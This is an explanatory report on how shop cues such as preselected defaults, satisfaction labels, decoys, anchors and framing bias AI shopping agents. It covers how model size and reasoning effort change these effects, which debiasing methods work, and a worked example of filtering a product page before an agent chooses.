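| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → almost 100% |

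With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preselected product at about the rate expected by chance, so the default no longer influenced its choices. No other model came close to that rate. The simple average of the six falls is about 9 points, or about 4 without Gemini 3.5 Flash.

No single model clearly showed both predicted changes. Reasoning reliably weakened the effect of the default in GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, and reliably strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label in GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The idea that reasoning makes an agent less open to one kind of influence and more open to another therefore fits the average of the six models better than it fits any one of them.

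Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time with reasoning off, so reasoning could not raise the rate any further. A rate of 100% also means infinite odds, which standard fitting methods cannot handle. Halimeh and colleagues used a Bayesian method that keeps the estimates finite by starting from a mild assumption that enormous effects are unlikely. They estimated that the label multiplied this model's odds of choosing the product by about 11,000, with a plausible range from 310 to 28 million. Only the lower end of that range is informative, because the rest depends heavily on the starting assumption.

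A rate of 100% doesn't show that the model gave the label much weight, either. In the price-equivalent audit, Buecheler and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept a premium of only 1.8% for headphones with the 10,000-customer best-seller claim, compared with 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The claims and products differ from those in the grocery, but Sonnet may have followed the satisfaction label every time because little else distinguished the products.

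Halimeh and colleagues also compared the three larger models with the three smaller ones. Averaged over both reasoning settings, preselection multiplied a product's odds by 4.6 in the larger models and 15.9 in the smaller ones. The satisfaction label showed the opposite pattern, multiplying the odds by 108 in the larger models and 18 in the smaller ones. The researchers had not predicted this split and treat it as exploratory. Each group has only three models, and choice rates at or near 100% inflate some of the figures. Haiku almost always accepted the preselected product, which raises the 15.9, and Sonnet always chose the labeled product, which raises the 108. The two Gemini models also come from different releases, so their difference may not be due to size.

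### Other explanations for the result

The prompt told agents to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have exaggerated the effect of defaults. An agent could treat a ticked box as one of those instructions and leave it ticked to obey the user. Every agent received the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain why reasoning reduced acceptance of defaults. But an agent that reasons for longer might be better at distinguishing a checkout instruction from a shop's suggestion, which would also reduce acceptance. Repeating the experiment without that instruction in the prompt would help settle this.

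The user also gave the agent no reason to reject the default, such as a request for the cheapest milk or the freshest bread, and either product would do for the meal. Accepting the preselected product let the agent complete a category without making a choice, which saved effort and did little harm. The result may not carry over to a preselected warranty that adds $30 to the bill.

The satisfaction label is a different case because it may be evidence of quality, so agents that use it are not necessarily being fooled. Suppose an honest shop's label identifies the better product 80% of the time. An agent that follows the label in 96% of its choices gets the better product 0.96 × 80% + 0.04 × 20% = 77.6% of the time. At 98%, it gets the better product 78.8% of the time, so the extra reasoning has helped the user slightly. If the shop instead sells the label to makers of poor products, and the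 label is right only 20% of the time, the same change lowers the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 21.2%.

The experiment provides good evidence that an agent's response to a page depends on its reasoning configuration, and that more reasoning does not reduce every response. It cannot show how reasoning changes the effects of decoys, anchors or framing, because neither cue was a decoy, an anchor or a restatement of the same facts.

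### More reasoning in the hidden-prize game

Cherep's PNAS study is a better test of whether reasoning leads to good choices, because its scored game with hidden prizes included both helpful and unhelpful cues. Prompting models to reason step by step did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. Models trained to reason did better, but mainly the larger ones. When the game highlighted a poor choice, o3 Mini followed the highlight 93% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 95%, compared with 57% for people. The full o3 and GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people.

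The study also varied reasoning effort in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 accepted the default basket 99% of the time at its minimal setting. Acceptance fell as effort rose, and at medium effort all three models accepted the default basket less often than people did. More effort also made GPT-5 less likely to follow a misleading highlight, but Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. GPT-5 accepted random suggestions early in the game 64% of the time at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, compared with 35% for people.

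The fall in default acceptance may not have been an improvement, because the game chose its default basket by a simple rule that tended to pick good baskets. People averaged 175 points with a default and 161 without.

In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal, and about 100 times as much at medium. A decision that cost a tenth of a cent at minimal effort would cost about 10 cents at medium. That would be worth paying to avoid a bad choice between $130 headphones, but perhaps not for each item in a weekly grocery order. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cost about three times as much with a default as without one, possibly because it used tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to evaluate the default.

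### Anchors and frames

Studies of older models suggested that larger size would reduce some biases and worsen others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models from 2023 and 2024. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to interpret evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five correctly. On six questions about preferences, larger models answered more like people and less in line with standard theory. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one.

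One of the preference questions framed the same choice in two ways. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

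If this pattern had continued, newer models would be harder to anchor, because anchoring distorts an estimate, but their choices would depend on framing much as people's do. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found neither in an October study of seven models. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and one with an irrelevant change, such as an anchor or a different frame, and the model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score for a bias was

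s = k × (average answer with the change − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. The average anchoring score was 0.163, so on an 11-option scale an anchor moved the answer by about 1.6 options. The framing score was −0.336, a shift of about 3.4 options in the opposite direction to people's. All seven models had positive anchoring scores and negative framing scores.

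A negative score still shows inconsistency, because the framing changed the answer. The negative score may also be specific to these scenarios. In the price-equivalent audit, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the seven models, favoured the "keep" wording over the "returns" wording, as one would expect people to.

Reasoning made no reliable difference to anchoring or framing. Across all six biases, scores were 0.031 further from zero with reasoning than without it, with a plausible range from −0.010 to 0.074, so reasoning is unlikely to have reduced bias much overall in these scenarios. But the study had only five scenarios per bias, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in anchoring or framing alone.

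Kraishan also recorded how many tokens the models actually used for reasoning, which often differed from the amount requested. The limits were 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its answers. The study therefore covers a fairly narrow range of reasoning lengths, and much longer reasoning might have a different effect. An experimenter who recorded only the setting could also compare two groups of answers with the same amount of reasoning without realizing it.

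Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. In the bargaining experiments by Takenami and colleagues, buyers running on o1 and QwQ were harder to anchor than other buyers. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Knipper and colleagues in which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models, though they did no better on other biases. But both studies compare different models, so the advantage could come from training rather than from reasoning at the time of the choice.

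Model size has no clearer effect on how strongly models respond to wording. The "keep" sentence had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, but a slightly smaller effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Claude Haiku 4.5. Sun and colleagues described purchases as treats or as routine and compared several sizes of the same open models. The two largest Qwen 3 models responded less to this wording than the two smallest, whereas Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as strongly as Gemma 3 4B. Enabling reasoning in the Qwen models did not reduce the effect at any of the four sizes and significantly increased it at two.

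Sun and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at inferring what a user wants from small hints. If so, some of the increase comes from models serving users better, but this doesn't apply when the hint comes from the shop.

Written reasoning can also make position bias worse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), three small open models had to explain their reasoning before choosing. Their estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. This may be because a model starts by discussing the first option and then argues itself into choosing it. These models are much weaker than those in current browsing agents, so the result is mainly a warning against assuming that explaining a choice makes it less biased.

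### Less bias and better decisions

A low bias score is good only if the agent still responds to the things that matter to its user. An agent that chose products at random would be useless for shopping but would pass nearly every bias test. A decoy would not raise the target's share, a "was" price would have no effect, and the "keep" and "returns" wordings would do equally well.

In a *Nature Machine Intelligence* comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) go further and question whether developers should try to remove these biases at all. The first of their two main arguments is that biases often come from shortcuts that work well in ordinary life. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% mortality rate because the treatment is good compared with the alternatives.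 A patient who responds to the wording is then using real information, as in Sher and McKenzie's argument.

The second argument is that removing a bias does not make a model neutral, because someone has to decide what the correct choice would have been, and that depends on values and circumstances. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A bias towards inaction would keep the car on its course, but correcting that bias would mean deciding that the car should turn, which is also a moral judgement.

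This argument is weaker for shopping than for moral dilemmas, because the user's wishes provide a standard, and no reasonable difference in values justifies buying a dominated option. It is stronger when a cue might be informative. Training an agent to ignore satisfaction labels would lower its bias score in the grocery experiment but make it worse at shopping wherever those labels are accurate.

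A useful test of larger models or longer reasoning would therefore measure how good the purchases are as well as how large the bias is. It could include honest and dishonest labels and reward an agent for telling them apart. The hidden-prize game did something similar with good and bad highlights, but few of the shopping experiments did.

### Which effects persist

There is the least evidence about the techniques that sellers could most easily use. For decoys, the closest comparison by size is the 2024 hiring experiment, but its two models differ in much more than size. The fake-deal test found large differences between current models, but it did not isolate the "was" price or vary reasoning. Empty cells in the table mark comparisons that seem to have no published test.

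| Effect | Larger models | More reasoning | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Stronger on average in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 | | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| "Was" prices | | | |
| Anchors in estimates | | No reliable change | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Qwen3 |
| Opening offers in bargaining | | Weaker in models trained to reason | o1 and QwQ, against GPT-4o and others |
| Equivalent wording | No consistent direction | No reliable change | Size: GPT-4o and mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Reasoning: same models as for anchors in estimates |
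| Treat or routine wording | Weaker in Qwen 3, stronger in Gemma 3 | No reduction, and stronger in two of four models | Qwen 3, Gemma 3 (size only) |
| Defaults in a shop | Weaker | Weaker, mostly in larger models | GPT-5.4 and mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Satisfaction label | Stronger | Slightly stronger, mostly in smaller models | Same six models as for defaults |
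| Misleading highlights | Weaker | Weaker in GPT-5, stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro | Size: o3 and GPT-5, each with its mini version. Reasoning: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Position in a list | | Stronger | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B |

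## Which debiasing methods work on agents

Larger models and longer reasoning don't reliably stop a shop's presentation of its products from biasing an agent's choices, so developers have looked for other ways to protect agents. Methods meant to reduce choice biases are called debiasing methods. Some try to change how the model thinks, for example by warning it about decoys. Others change the choice it faces, for example by removing the decoy before the model sees it. Researchers have mostly tested the first kind, which usually needs only an extra sentence or two in the prompt.

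### Warnings

Warnings often fail to debias people. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, cite research in which anchoring and framing effects persisted even when people knew about the bias, were experts or had an incentive to be accurate.

In their 2024 hiring experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov tested a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example of a biased decision and recommended ways to avoid one. It made no significant difference overall with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the decoy effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but slightly increased it for other jobs. A reversal is still a bias, because the model then avoids the target when a decoy is present, even if the target is the better candidate. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role, some of which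 called for unbiased decisions, made no reliable difference either. With only six jobs, these tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning against a misleading number, using a model that grades other models' work. GPT-4.1 scored the same summary many times on a scale from 0 to 5. In some trials, the prompt described the summary as a revision that had earlier scored 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers had made up these scores. One version of the prompt told the model to disregard them, and another told it to analyse each criterion step by step:

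| Prompt | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With a warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning did not change how far the earlier score shifted the average. The average rose from 3.82 to 4.04 in trials with an earlier score, but it rose by about as much in trials without one.

With the warning, the model also gave about the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The anchoring index, which compares a high anchor with a low one, would therefore have fallen to about zero, even though seeing any earlier score still lowered the model's score by nearly half a point. A test of warnings about "was" prices would need some trials with no "was" price to detect this kind of effect.

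The warning worked better when the earlier judgement was a label. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 classified 219 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. A wrong label in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label.

General instructions to avoid bias can also make answers worse. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised the average accuracy of three models on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%, but lowered it from 33.4% to 16.8% on questions about mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose). An agent spending a user's gift card could face both kinds of question in one purchase. Bini and colleagues, however, report that prompting models to make rational decisions reduced their biases, though they tested models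 from 2023 and 2024.

A warning uses slightly more tokens (6.2% more in the grading experiment) and may help against some misleading labels. The evidence does not support relying on warnings against decoys or anchors.

### Asking the model to think again

Asking people to consider the opposite works better than asking them to be fair. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people judged studies of the death penalty more evenly when they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. Telling them to be unbiased had little effect.

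*Could you be wrong* (2025) applies this idea to language models by asking a model whether its answer could be wrong. GPT-4o could describe omission bias, a preference for harmful inaction over harmful action, and recognise it in its own answers. A browsing agent would have to be asked before it pays. Recognising a bias does not guarantee a better choice, and no published study seems to have tested this prompt in a shop.

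A less specific request to reconsider can backfire. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested several remedies on two small models from 2024, using 100 questions such as the number of fjords in Norway. The table gives the share of questions that showed clear anchoring:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
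| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Another turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Helpful background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Setting a standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last method made a large improvement, and only with Llama. With Qwen, it reduced the effect of anchors that came from a question about the same quantity but increased the effect of irrelevant ones, such as the number on a slot machine. Training the models on unanchored conversations reduced the shares slightly, to 33.3% and 37.0%.

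An earlier paper, Lou's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), also found that step-by-step reasoning, reflection and an instruction to ignore the anchor were not enough for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. It recommended giving the model hints from several angles, but the result for background facts in Llama suggests that more information does not always help. Huang and colleagues consider Nguyen's 2024 study of remedies for anchoring too narrow to generalise from because it covered only financial prediction.

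In the grading experiment, step-by-step analysis increased the shift by about half and used 17.7% more tokens. Kraishan got slightly better results in October 2026 with a narrower instruction, telling seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, compared with an average anchoring score of 0.163. That would leave about nine tenths of the effect, and with only five questions, the fall was not statistically significant.

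Raising an agent's reasoning level does not replace these prompts. In Halimeh and colleagues' online grocery test, more reasoning weakened the effect of defaults but slightly strengthened the effect of satisfaction labels.

### Examples, personalities and rewritten prompts

Morewedge and colleagues found in 2015 that a single session with a training game that gave people feedback on their mistakes reduced several of their biases for at least two months. By contrast, showing a language model examples of human choices may make it more like its user but is a poor way to make it less biased, because the examples contain people's biases and the model may copy them. In the hidden-prize game, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected every default until it saw examples of human play. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copied reported choices even when those choices were uninformative.

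Giving the model a personality has unpredictable effects. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, prompted four models to adopt traits such as agreeableness. In an admissions task, GPT-4o's anchoring score was 0.112 with no assigned personality, 0.101 when it was told to be conscientious and 0.338 when it was told to be agreeable. All five traits tested brought GPT-4o's small framing effect close to zero. In Llama 3 8B, neuroticism raised the anchoring score from 0.059 to 0.840. A developer might make a shopping assistant friendly without knowing that this could affect its judgement.

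Rewriting the prompt has produced more promising results. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite biased prompts before answering them. They built a set of 13,465 test prompts and reported that this "self-help" method effectively reduced humanlike biases without anyone having to write examples for each bias. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) points out that existing methods struggle when a prompt contains several biases at once. It proposes having the model repeatedly check whether the prompt is biased, identify the bias and rewrite the prompt.

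That limitation matters because shop pages often contain several cues at once. Rewriting is probably the best of these prompting methods, because it changes what the model reads before the model chooses. A rewriter could express both "9 in 10 buyers keep it" and "1 in 10 buyers returns it" as a 10% return rate, but it might also drop a useful fact or keep a decoy that looks like an ordinary product.

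### When AI advises people

A model can identify a bias correctly and still give advice that makes it worse. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial that the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, ran in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI help, a second could click to ask an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third saw the assistant's advice by default. For a fourth group, the assistant asked questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

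In one question, half of each group chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. The other half could also choose print alone for $125, which was a decoy for the combined subscription. Without AI help, adding the decoy lowered the online subscription's share by about 10 percentage points but did not raise the combined subscription's share, so there was no attraction effect. Among people who saw the AI advice by default, adding the decoy lowered the online subscription's share by about 30 points.

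BIT's tests of the assistant suggest a reason. Without the decoy, it could describe the $125 price as an anchor and steer people towards the cheaper subscription. When the print-only option was included as a decoy, the assistant could correctly explain that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, and then call that subscription the most logical choice.

The advice was much more useful against anchoring. Participants estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a number they knew was random, either 100 or 50,000. Without AI help, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among those who saw 50,000, which gives an anchoring index of 0.48 (24,000 divided by the 49,900 gap between the two numbers). With advice shown by default, the difference was about 2,000, an index of 0.04. The assistant could supply the factual answer to this question (about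 9,900), whereas the right magazine subscription depends on what the reader wants.

The reflective questions did not reliably reduce either effect. On a later decoy question with no AI help, the four groups did not differ significantly, so the advice seems to have had no lasting influence. Dropout makes all these results less certain. Only 70% of participants who saw advice by default finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT calculates that in the worst case the difference in dropout could have greatly weakened or reversed some findings.

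### Changing what the agent sees

The alternative to correcting the model's thinking is to keep the cue away from the model. Research on people supports this approach. When Tversky and Kahneman presented their pairs of gambles combined, everyone avoided the dominated combination that most people had chosen when the gambles were presented separately. Russo found in 1977 that supermarket shoppers saved more when the shop posted unit prices in a single sorted list than when it put them on separate shelf labels.

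An agent's harness could automatically remove badges and "was" prices from pages, using the same technique that Cherep and colleagues used in ABxLab to add cues. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt, because they found no instruction that reliably cancels their effect.

A decoy cannot influence a model that never sees it, so removing the cue recreates the control condition of the experiment that measured its effect. This works only if a separate model call or an ordinary program cleans up the page first. If an agent reads the whole page and then writes itself a list without the decoy, the decoy is still in its prompt. Researchers have yet to establish how reliably software can find these cues on real pages and how much useful information it would remove along with them.

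### From raw page to purchase

In an invented example, a user wants a waterproof speaker for camping. It must cost at most $100 including delivery and have a battery life of at least 12 hours. The shop lists these five, all waterproof:

| Speaker | Price | Delivery | Battery | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $80 | Free | 20 hours | "Was $140", "Best seller", "9 in 10 buyers keep it" |
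| Cedar | $88 | Free | 18 hours | |
| Elm | $95 | Free | 21 hours | |
| Alder | $60 | Free | 14 hours | "1 in 10 buyers returns it" |
| Fir | $52 | $15 | 13 hours | "Only 3 left" |

The agent asks the user how much extra battery life is worth before opening the page, and the user says up to $3 for each extra hour. If the agent set its criteria after reading the page, the page might influence them. In ABxLab, stated preferences made six models from 2025 largely ignore persuasive notes. Nobody seems to have tested exact trade-offs such as $3 per hour of battery life.

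A separate call then copies the relevant facts into a plain table. It adds delivery to the price, so Fir costs $67, and records both return rates as 10%. It leaves out the "was" price, the badge and the stock warning.

Extracting the facts into a table should remove the framing effect, but it could strengthen other effects. When Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the product cards as structured data, one best-seller claim had a larger effect than in ordinary text. A table also makes it easier to see that one product dominates another. In people, decoys work best when the options are described with numbers, so a table that still includes the decoys might make them more effective.

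Next, a program compares every pair of speakers and deletes the dominated ones. Birch is cheaper than Cedar and lasts longer, so the program deletes Cedar, a classic decoy for Birch. It also deletes Fir, because Alder lasts longer and is cheaper once delivery is included. Fir has the lowest listed price, so the program would have kept it if it had ignored delivery.

The rule keeps Elm because it lasts an hour longer than Birch, though it costs $15 more. Elm is still nearly dominated, so it could make Birch look like good value. It also makes Birch the middle option, which could help Birch through the compromise effect. A looser rule could ignore battery differences of 5% or less, but it would then remove Elm even for a user who needs 21 hours.

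The user's own valuation offers a better rule. Subtracting $3 for each hour above 12 gives an adjusted price:

adjusted price = delivered price − $3 × (battery hours − 12).

Adjusted for hours, which this user values at $3 each, the prices are $54 for Alder, $56 for Birch and $68 for Elm. Alder is the best choice because Birch's six extra hours cost $20 but are worth only $18 to this user. A program can calculate this without a language model's judgement, so once the table is correct, wording and list order can't affect the result.

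Many users could not put a price on an hour of battery life. The model would then have to choose among the Alder, Birch and Elm speakers, and the order of the list could affect its choice. Three speakers can be listed in six orders, so the harness can run the choice once in each order and count how often the model picks each speaker. It should also vary any letters that label the speakers, because models tend to favour some letters over others. If the model always picks the first speaker listed, each speaker is picked twice. The agent should treat that tie as a sign that it has no real preference, and ask the user.

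Shuffling the order of the options does not remove a framing effect. Suppose the table had kept the original return-rate sentences and the model was choosing only between Birch and Alder. If being first adds 20 percentage points to a speaker's share and Birch's "keep" sentence adds another 20, Birch wins 90% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second. Its average across the two orders is 70%, so shuffling cancels the effect of order but leaves the full 20 points from the wording.

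Taking a majority vote would strengthen the bias toward Birch, because pooling runs reduces the random variation that sometimes lets Alder win. With three runs in each order, Birch would win a majority about 76% of the time and tie about 19% of the time. Alder would win about 4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run in a random order.

Shuffling the options did not remove these biases in experiments. Valkanova and Yordanov still found a decoy effect after combining the results from all six candidate orders. Buecheler and colleagues balanced the order of their products, and the "keep" wording still had a large effect on GPT-4o.

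Finally, the agent checks the basket against the user's criteria. If the checkout page has preselected a $12 protection plan, Alder costs $72 instead of $60, and its adjusted price rises to $66, which is higher than Birch's. A program can catch this by comparing the total with the table.

If a second model checks the first one's choice, it should make its own choice from the table before it sees the first. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 messages that an older model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it labelled them from scratch, but only 11.3% when the prompt presented the task as a revision and included the old label.

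There seems to be no published test of the whole procedure on a browsing agent, and the evidence for its steps varies:

| Step | Problem it addresses | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set criteria in advance | Badges and praise | Needs the user did not mention | Partly tested in a web shop |
| Hide badges and "was" prices | Their effect on the choice | Cues the software does not recognise | Inferred from trials without the cues |
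| Extract facts into a table | Framing | Decoys and position bias | Inferred |
| Delete dominated products | Classic decoys | Nearly dominated products | Inferred from trials without decoys |
| Shuffle and pool | Position bias | Framing and decoys | Tested in text prompts |
| Check the basket | Preselected extras | Mistakes in the criteria | Inferred, with a related test on labels |

### Lost information and extra cost

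Hiding a cue can remove useful information. If two products look identical apart from a satisfaction label, an agent that cannot see the label picks the better product only half the time. Hiding the label therefore helps only if the label is wrong more often than right, and a developer may not know whether it is.

It might be better to keep a seller's claim but label its source. In Wang's experiment with software tools, a "Sponsored" label made four of five models less likely to choose a listing with a lot of sales language. A table could similarly record "seller claims 10,000 customers" and leave the field for independent evidence blank.

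Hiding one cue from an agent should remove roughly that cue's own effect and leave the effects of the others in place. Buecheler and colleagues tested a best-seller claim, an expert recommendation and a stock warning on GPT-4o, separately and in combination. They found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened one another, although with only six product pairs they could not rule out a moderate interaction.

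Sellers could also adapt to a filter. Buecheler and colleagues measured nine cues on GPT-4o and chose the strongest. When they measured it again on new data, its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine. A seller could search in the same way for wording that a list of banned phrases does not cover. A table limited to named facts, such as price and battery life, would be harder to get around, but it could leave out an unusual feature that the user wants.

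Repeated runs cost money, but a developer can limit how many are needed. Testing every order takes 6 runs for three products and 120 for five. Rotating the list so that each product appears once in each position takes five runs for five products, but does not cover every combination of neighbours. If one run costs 2 cents, six cost 12 cents, which is reasonable for an $80 speaker but not for a $1 tin of tomatoes. Deleting dominated products before shuffling keeps this cost down, because the program can identify them without calling the model.
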